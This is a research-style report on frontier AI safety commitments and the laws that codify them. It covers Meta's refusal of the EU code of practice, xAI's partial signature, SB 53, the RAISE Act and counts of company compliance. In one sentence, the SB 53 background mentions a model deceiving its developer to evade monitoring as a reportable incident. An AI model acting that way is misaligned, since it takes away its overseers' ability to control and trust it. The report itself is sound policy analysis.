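# AI companies that refuse voluntary safety commitments, and laws that make common practice compulsory

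## Background: from company pledges to binding rules, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have asked the few companies that train the most capable AI models to make public promises about safety. Most companies accepted most of the promises, but some declined. The best-known refusal came in July 2025, when Meta turned down the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states, starting with California, enacted laws that require some of what the companies had promised.

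In this report, a codifying law is one that requires companies to do what many already do by choice. Supporters of these laws often argue that most developers already do what the law requires, so it mainly affects those that do not. Whether they are right depends on several factual questions that are easy to confuse.

### Developers, frameworks and reports

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California law defines the term more precisely, by computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in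 the previous calendar year, and the heavier duties apply only to large developers. The European Union's threshold for its most demanding rules is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are examples on either definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites estimates from May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. By those estimates, three models are above the Californian line (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4) and around fifteen are between the two lines. The count is a poor guide to which companies the law covers, because it relies on outside estimates and omits models whose training compute Epoch could not estimate. But it does show how much the size of the group depends on where the line is drawn, which also affects any statement about "most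 developers".

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. For example, a framework might set a threshold at the ability to give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company will add before releasing a model that reaches that threshold.

A transparency report covers a single model. The company publishes it when it releases the model, usually calling it a system card or model card. The report for a new chatbot might state its intended uses and the languages it supports, and summarise the company's tests of whether the model could carry out a cyberattack.

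California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's monitoring, even if no one is harmed, provided this happens outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public will not see the reports, because California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information.

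### From pledges to statutes

The main steps came in this order.

- July 2023: seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the White House commitments, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. They promised to test their models before release and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do.
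- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, Meta and xAI among them, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the text and the names; more companies joined later, and CSIS counts 20.
- July 2025: the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary way to show compliance with its AI Act. The Act's own duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) set enforcement to start a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.
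- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. As Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
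- July 2026: Illinois enacted a similar law and added a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give its starting date as 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following a year later.

The White House and Seoul commitments were voluntary in a different sense from the Code. A company that broke a White House or Seoul promise faced no legal penalty, and a company that never made one had no duty. A company that refuses the Code must still obey the AI Act, and gives up only a convenient way of proving that it does.

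The seven companies that made voluntary commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the full text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). All seven signed commitments again at Seoul. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists five of them as signatories of the Code, but not Meta or Inflection.

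### Refusing, signing in part, and failing to deliver

Meta is a clear example of a company refusing to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported on 1 August 2025 that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed and Meta had declined. An open refusal is stronger evidence that a company will not sign than its absence from the list, because providers may sign at any time. An absent company may also have no model on the European market, or may not have decided whether to sign.

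xAI did something else, although Bertuzzi's list puts it with the signatories. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI announced that it would sign the last of these, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. On the other two subjects it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. So "xAI signed the Code" and "xAI did not sign the Code" are both half right, and a tally of signatories that forces a yes or no will get this case wrong either way.

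Other companies sign commitments but do not deliver on them. At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. For the Seoul promises, CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. These grades are one group's judgement of quality, and a C does not prove that a company broke a promise. A missed deadline is better evidence, where there was a deadline. Signatories to the Code have more leeway, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) accepts that they may need time and commits the Commission to treating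 those that have not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith.

A non-signatory is a company that could have accepted a commitment and did not. It may or may not be a laggard, which is a developer that does not do what most comparable developers do, whether or not it promised to. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so its refusal of the Code does not show whether it publishes a safety framework. A company may object to a code's copyright chapter or legal form and still test its models as carefully as its rivals do. The Commission allows for this and expects a provider outside the Code to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them one by one with the measures in the Code. Such a provider could in principle carry out every measure in the Code without signing, but it would receive more requests for information from the EU's AI Office.

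A company can also sign a commitment and still be a laggard. A Seoul signatory would be one if it had no framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, when most of the other signatories had one. Because lagging is defined by comparison with peers, a company can also break its word without being a laggard. In the Bletchley example, if three of the four developers had not given access, those three were not laggards in the sense just defined, however poorly they had kept their word, because they were in the majority. The fourth was ahead of its peers.

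### The argument about laggards

The case for codifying laws appears in the laws themselves. In its findings for SB 53 the California legislature declared that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported in a way that was consistent and sufficient. The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, put it more briefly in a press release on the California State Senate website: the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Set out in steps, with X standing for some safety measure, the argument runs:

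1. Most frontier developers already do X.
2. A few do not.
3. The few gain an advantage by leaving X out, or they put other people at risk.
4. The law requires no more than X.
5. So the law mainly burdens the few.

The first premise is a claim about how many developers do X, so it needs to specify X, the group of developers and the date. If X is "publishes a safety framework", the Seoul promises support the premise, though promising to publish a framework is not the same as publishing one. If X is "tests for dangerous capabilities and reports the results", the premise looks doubtful. CSIS quotes the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing of this kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, concluded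 that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. Three months later the legislature declared frameworks a best practice. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns transparency in general and the second a single type of document. But the report included safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where information was lacking, so the legislature's finding doesn't prove that openness about test results was common.

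Premise 2 requires naming the companies that supposedly lagged. For each, there must be a date by which most comparable developers had published the document or taken the measure and the company had not. The law must also cover the company. A developer that trains below 10²⁶ operations and publishes nothing may well be lagging in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 would not affect it. If every company without X were below that threshold, the premise would be false for the companies the law covers, although it would be true of the industry as a whole.

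The third premise is that a laggard gains an advantage or puts others at risk, and these two claims need different evidence. An advantage would show in money or time, for example if a developer released a model weeks earlier by skipping tests, or if a rival cut its own testing to keep up. Risk to others would show in an incident, or in evaluations where the laggard's model gave dangerous help that other models withheld. A company's silence alone proves neither claim, since it may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Andrews, in *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, quotes Anthropic, which backed the bill, as warning that without it developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a forecast, and Anthropic has an interest in its rivals bearing costs it already bears. A documented case of a developer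 cutting back for this reason would be much stronger evidence.

Testing premise 4 requires comparing each clause of the statute with what companies did before it passed. There is some reason to expect a close match. CSIS compared six state bills with the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that the bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Legislators in California and New York removed a duty to use outside evaluators before the final text, and a bill without the parts companies resisted will tend to resemble what companies do. The match is more doubtful for clauses with no clear precedent in the pledges. In the White House and Seoul commitments, companies promised only to work toward sharing information with governments, whereas developers must report a critical incident within 15 days in California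 and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit requirement is even further from common practice, and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer the first time it fails to comply with its own framework. The company may still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company's conduct may be the same as before, but its obligation is heavier, so "no more than X" has to refer to what the company does and not to what it risks.

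Even if all four premises are true, step 5 does not quite follow. It also assumes that the law covers the few companies that refuse voluntary commitments, and that making a common practice compulsory places little burden on the others. Comparing each company's documents from before and after 1 January 2026 would help test the conclusion. First frameworks from companies that had none would support it, and long additions by companies that had published for years would count against it. Dougherty also records that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which is consistent with compliance being a small burden for them. Their support is equally consistent with other motives, including the one OpenAI's representative gave, the hope that aligned state laws would set a national direction.

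Anthropic's forecast complicates the check. If developers that now publish would otherwise have stopped, then much of the law's effect is to keep already compliant companies publishing. A before-and-after comparison would miss that effect, because the companies' documents need not change.

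## Recording who refused, what they refused and why

People who argue about laggards have to name them, and they often take the names from a list of companies that did not sign a commitment. Such a list mixes open refusals with delays, partial signatures and silence. A more useful record gives, for each case, the exact text of the commitment, who could have signed it, the date, whether the company refused all or part of it, the reason it gave, and any later change of position.

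The first entry is harder to complete than it looks. The Code went through three drafts before its final version, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, so an objection to a draft may concern a clause that was later removed. A researcher working from headlines could also easily count one commitment as two, because reports may give it different titles. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

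Voluntary commitments also differ in who could have signed them. The EU's AI Office invited all providers of general-purpose models to sign the Code, according to CADE's *AI office opens signature process for General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Many companies are therefore absent from it, most of them irrelevant to frontier safety. The American government makes its testing agreements with one company at a time, so a company's absence from them means little unless the government had approached it.

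Each entry should quote the company's reason and name the person who gave it. If the company gave no reason, the space for it should stay empty.

| Text | Company | Position | Reason given | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Meta | Refused all of it, 18 July 2025 | Legal uncertainties; measures beyond the AI Act | None by September 2026 |
| The Code | xAI | Accepted the safety and security chapter only, 31 July 2025 | Copyright rules go too far; other parts harm innovation | None by September 2026 |
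| The Code | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No signature | No known statement | None by September 2026 |
| US pre-release testing | Meta | Had not agreed by late June 2026 | Said it hoped to sign soon | No known signature |
| White House accord | Microsoft, Amazon | Attended the meeting but did not sign, 29 September 2026 | Unclear | No known signature |

Only the first two rows record a refusal with a stated reason.

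### Meta's refusal of the Code

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the European Commission published the Code, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the company would not sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two reasons, that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports that Kaplan also said Meta shared European businesses' fear that this "over-reach" would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies hoping to build on them. Meta had criticised the Commission's work on these models before, saying it stifled innovation.

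Meta refused before the EU's member states had endorsed the Code. On the day of Kaplan's post, the Commission published further guidance on how to comply with the rules, and Meta evidently did not wait to see whether it would settle any of the uncertainties. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since the Act's duties were due to begin two weeks later and the company had to plan for them. It matters more that Meta still had not signed by September 2026, though it could have done so at any time.

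Kaplan's post did not identify the legal uncertainties, but the AI Act and the Code contain at least one. Article 53(4) of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Only providers that follow European harmonised standards get the stronger protection of a formal presumption of conformity, and no such standards existed for these models in July 2025. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could therefore, in principle, carry out every measure and still be found in breach of the Act, and opponents could quote its public promise in court.

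But Meta had to choose between signing and not signing, and the Act leaves companies uncertain either way. A single clause in Article 55 covers how companies assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code's safety chapter explains at length how a company might do this. A company that rejects the chapter has to work out for itself what will satisfy the regulator.

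The European Commission made the same comparison when it published the Code, saying that signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. This was a general case for signing, made before Kaplan's post, and not a reply to Meta. The Commission has an interest in persuading providers to sign, but it can also deliver these benefits because its AI Office supervises the providers. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, which settled one question that was still open when Kaplan wrote. Kaplan's first reason therefore points to a real gap in the protection that signing gives, but it does not explain why Meta would face less uncertainty outside the Code.

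The second reason is easier to check, and a comparison of particular measures gives Kaplan some support. According to the Code's own text, which Paul, Weiss quotes, it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", but the drafters' description of their own work does not settle whether that is true.

One such measure is outside evaluation. As CSIS points out, the Act does not require it, though a recital (an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own) mentions independent external testing as one option. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must use qualified independent evaluators for their most advanced models, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. On copyright, Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU law, including respect for rights holders who opt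 out of having their work used. The Code's copyright chapter adds two measures that the Act's articles do not mention, safeguards against infringing outputs and a contact point for complaints.

So Kaplan was right that some of the Code's measures go further than the wording of the Act. His claim that they go "far beyond the scope" of the Act is more doubtful, because the Act's duties are broad. A regulator could reasonably hold that nobody can evaluate a dangerous model properly without outside evaluators, in which case the Code only spells out what the Act already implies. His complaint is also somewhat weaker because the Code is optional.

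Neither reason explains why Meta refused the whole Code. The Code's three chapters are separate documents, and the core of the transparency chapter is a standard form for recording information about a model. If outside evaluators or copyright were the obstacle, Meta could have signed the remaining chapters. Less than two weeks later, xAI signed only part of the Code.

Meta was willing to make other safety commitments. It was one of seven companies that agreed to the Biden administration's AI safeguards in 2023 (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023), and it signed the Seoul commitments the following year. No regulator enforced either set of commitments.

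### Who has signed, and on what terms

xAI's partial signature is more informative than Meta's refusal, because it shows which parts the company objected to. In its announcement xAI said that it supported AI safety, described the copyright provisions as overreach, and called other requirements harmful to innovation. That is close to Kaplan's second reason in substance, but it left xAI inside the chapter that matters most for severe risks.

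Some companies complained and signed the Code anyway. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral, the French developer, was among the European firms that asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, and that the Commission declined. Mistral is now on the list of signatories. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced on 30 July 2025 that the company would sign, but warned in the same blog post that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets. Google and Meta made overlapping complaints about the same text within a fortnight and reached opposite decisions, so the complaints alone cannot explain Meta's refusal. Meta either gave them more weight or had a further reason that Google lacked.

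In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories. Six are large American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The other fifteen are Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only.

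The list has become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission announced some 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. Ten days later, Malta's data protection regulator still described the list as the signatories "so far", in IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). A year after the announcement there were four or five fewer, depending on whether the first count included xAI. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear, but that would not explain a fall. Whatever the cause, the large developers in the first reports (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) all remain. Because the list changes, citations of it need the date of the copy used.

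Many of the 21 companies on the list are small or specialised, and the Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so the list's length is weak evidence about frontier developers. It is more useful to compare the handful of American companies that train frontier models, of which only Meta has signed no part of the Code.

The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the Commission's list. They provide general-purpose models and could have accepted the AI Office's invitation, so they are non-signatories in the sense used here. But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is known to have made a statement like Kaplan's. They may have stayed silent only because they doubt the EU can enforce its rules against them, or because they intend to comply by other means. Chinese developers don't always avoid such commitments. Zhipu, a Beijing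 company, was one of the original Seoul signatories, though it isn't on the Commission's list either. The evidence is not enough to call these companies refusers.

### Meta and testing by the American government

The second case concerning Meta comes from the United States. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participants to five. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had been working with the centre since 2024, and their agreements continued on updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

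The agreements are more intrusive for a company than publishing a document. They let government evaluators examine a model before and after its public release. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

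On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before passing them to trusted partners. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models for review, and that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cautions that this account rests on the newspaper's own reporting, since Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails said. Whether Meta was the only one also depends on which developers count as major. Amazon, which trains its own models and signed the Code, is not among the five participants either.

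Meta's reply, "We hope to sign the agreement soon", is the headline of Hale (2026). Kaplan had defended the company's absence on principle a year earlier, but this time Meta did not. There appears to be no public report that it has signed since. The right entry is therefore "had not agreed by late June 2026, said it intended to, outcome unknown". Calling this a refusal would overstate it, though Meta's stated intention becomes less credible the longer it goes without a reported signing. If Meta released a new frontier model that the government had not tested, that would be good evidence that the delay had become a refusal in practice.

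Outsiders cannot judge whether Meta had grounds to hesitate, because they cannot read all the terms. The administration settled its testing framework under the June order only in August, after the reports about Meta, and had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By contrast, anyone can check Kaplan's objections to the Code against its text.

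### An accord that Meta helped to write

At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord mentioned above. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable.

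Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

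Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Stan reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were both at the lunch. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the Code, so their absence should not be read as reluctance about safety commitments. Microsoft had also accepted testing by the American and British governments in May 2026, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that rigorous testing is essential to trust in advanced systems. Meta signed the accord but had not, as far as is known, joined the testing. Whether Meta or Microsoft ranks higher on willingness to sign therefore depends on which agreement is used.

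The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. One company signed it even though it had refused a European code partly for going beyond the law, and that company's chief executive reportedly wrote the accord's first draft.

### Telling sincere reasons from convenient ones

Companies give, or observers attribute to them, five main kinds of reason for refusing: legal exposure, the open release of model weights, cost, rivalry with other developers, and objection to the regulator. Several can be true at once. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives directly, but its conduct can provide evidence of whether a reason is sincere. A sincere company will usually point to a specific clause, refuse no more than its objection covers, and change its position if someone removes the obstacle. A company that gives a reason because it is convenient tends to keep it general,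 and often switches to a new one once somebody has answered it.

**Legal exposure** is the reason Kaplan gave first, and Meta's record fits it fairly well. The company accepted the commitments of 2023 and 2024 and the accord of 2026, none of which carries a legal penalty, and refused the one text that a regulator uses when enforcing a statute. But the record would also fit if Meta signs whatever places no burden on it. Meta's practice can help separate the two explanations, because a company worried only about liability has no reason to avoid the measures themselves and should be carrying out most of them without signing. Meta described an updated safety framework and published safety reports in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. This counts in its favour, although a company's description of its own work can't show how closely that work matches the Code.

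Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then cannot withdraw the model or see how people use it, which makes a duty to monitor or limit misuse much harder to meet. Kaplan did not mention this difficulty in his two reasons, though commentators might suppose it was Meta's real concern because the company built its reputation in AI on open releases. Mistral and Black Forest Labs also publish weights, and both signed. An objection of this kind would be more convincing if the company signed for the models it keeps closed, or proposed wording that open developers could meet.

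Cost is a poor explanation for a company of Meta's size refusing to sign the Code, when much smaller firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA have signed. The explanation could still be sincere if the expense came from delay, since weeks of testing before release may cost a frontier developer more than the testers' salaries. An estimate that the company made before it refused, or a release date that the measure would have pushed back, would support it. A claim about cost should compare the expense of signing with that of staying outside the Code, since a company that doesn't sign must prove compliance in another way.

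Rivalry is the reason a company is least likely to admit. A developer may refuse to sign a text because a competitor wrote it, or because signing would slow a launch while others go ahead. Rivalry could explain why Microsoft and Amazon are absent from an accord that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, but nothing public establishes this. Private messages would be the best proof. Without them, one could watch whether the company adopts the same measures under another name, or signs once the text no longer looks like a rival's project. A company that offers to sign if its competitors do too is probably telling the truth when it says it fears falling behind.

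Kaplan's post opened with an objection to the regulator, that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". If this were the whole explanation, Meta should have been willing to accept similar scrutiny from an authority it trusted more. Yet in June 2026 it was still outside the American testing agreements, while Microsoft had signed with both Washington and London. The accord, however, supports that explanation, because in it Meta agreed to an independent external auditor after refusing a Code whose safety chapter includes independent external evaluators. An auditor checks a company's controls and an evaluator tests its model, but a company that appoints an auditor has given up any general objection to outsiders. Meta's quarrel with the Code will look like one about European law if it appoints a genuinely independent auditor and publishes the findings, but if it appoints nobody, its signature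 on the accord will be weak evidence either way.

On present evidence, legal exposure and distrust of the European regulator together explain Meta's refusal of the Code better than cost or open release does. They do not explain the delay over American testing. The most useful missing document is a list of the measures Meta considers excessive and the alternatives it uses. Meta has to show the Commission how it complies with the Act without the Code, and outsiders would learn far more from a public version of that explanation than they did from Kaplan's post.

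## Measuring what most developers already do

To claim that most developers already do X, one has to count how many in a given group do it. The result depends on which companies are in the group, how X is worded, the date, and what evidence is enough for a yes. Signing a commitment is weak evidence that a company keeps it. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by the end of 2025.

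For SB 53, the count should stop at 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, because a company that published its first framework in January 2026 may only have been obeying the law. Later conduct could also understate how common the practice had been, since companies were retreating from safety pledges by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Strictly, even December is a little late, because Newsom signed the law in September, which gave companies three months to prepare, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August. A document from before August 2025 is therefore better evidence of voluntary practice than one from the autumn.

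### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough count, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. Seven of the indicators cover the promise of public reporting, including whether the company reports its model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluation results.

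The researchers assessed 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgements. For each one, they looked for documents the company had released by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and research papers. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Agreement of 76% is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

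The answer was yes in 256 cases, for an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

An average of this kind does not measure common practice, because it combines promises that every company kept with promises that none kept. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. The argument about laggards should therefore use the share of companies that satisfied a given indicator.

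That share can depend heavily on which companies are counted. Only five of the 16 companies (31%) had reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, which had six members at the time. Among its members the share was 83%, with Microsoft the exception. The forum is the better comparison for SB 53, which applies only to frontier developers, since many of the other companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly build products for businesses.

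The forum's members also did better overall, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Most members earned one point out of 30 for membership itself, because one indicator covers belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that is far too little to explain the gap.

Another indicator is whether frontier developers had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were two of the 16 developers, and two of the six in the forum.

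Some questions do not apply to every company, and the scoring is inconsistent in these cases. Watermarking of audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84%. In contrast, companies that largely do not develop models could still score zero on the security of model weights, which lowers that average.

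Wang and colleagues highlight weight security as the worst result, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. But their table shows Palantir with a yes on all three security indicators, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's three points. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the six forum members, whose models are the most worth stealing, averaged only 44%.

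### Silence and inaction

A yes in this study means that the searchers found a company document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of the promise. A zero means only that they found none. The company may have done nothing, done the work without publishing evidence of it, or published evidence that the searchers missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything.

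Companies' silence is easiest to excuse when it concerns how they secure their model weights, because describing their defences in detail may help thieves. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators from public documents, so some disclosure must be possible. Meta may also have scored zero because it released its main models openly and so had fewer weights to keep secret.

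DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, but has not published the results. A study that relied on published documents would give DeepSeek a zero, even though it may well be doing the tests.

A yes can also overstate what a company does. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though it encrypts messages on its platforms end to end and so cannot detect when someone uses them to sexually exploit children. The researchers decided to give credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

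When some companies don't disclose whether they follow a practice, researchers can report a range for the share that follow it. If *y* of *n* companies have documented the practice and *u* have disclosed nothing either way, the true share lies between *y/n* and *(y + u)/n*, assuming the documents are accurate.

Outside testing before release is a good example. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) examined the main models of eight companies, using evidence up to 8 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described such testing in their own documents, while xAI and Z.ai described it only in reply to the institute's survey. The institute found no mention of it from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The share of companies that used outside testers is therefore at least 38% based on published documents, or at least 63% if the survey replies are counted,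 and could be as high as 100% in either case. The claim that most of these companies used outside testers depends on two survey replies that nobody has independently verified.

The range disappears when the practice is itself a publication, because what a company does in private doesn't affect whether it has published a framework. Published frameworks and model reports are therefore much easier to count than testing or security practices.

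### The Seoul promises

Compliance with the Seoul commitments can be counted this way because each signatory promised to publish a particular document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, says that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework and that eight of the twenty signatories had "likewise" failed to honour the commitment. It is unclear whether the eight include the three. If they do not, 11 companies had published no framework and nine had kept the promise.

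The count comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares published frameworks and lists twelve companies that had one in December 2025. A separate METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight. Six of them had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral, Inflection, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung are less clear cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

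Twelve of the 20 companies is 60%. Excluding the three Chinese companies raises the share to 12 of 17, or 71%, only because all three were counted as a no. Whether to exclude them should therefore depend on the question being asked. It might be reasonable when asking what companies do under Western political pressure, but not when asking about the whole industry. Other choices about which companies to count are just as defensible.

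| Group | Published a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Signatories outside China | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| All signatories, with IBM and Samsung counted as yes | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| The sixteen original signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | 7 of 7 | 100% |

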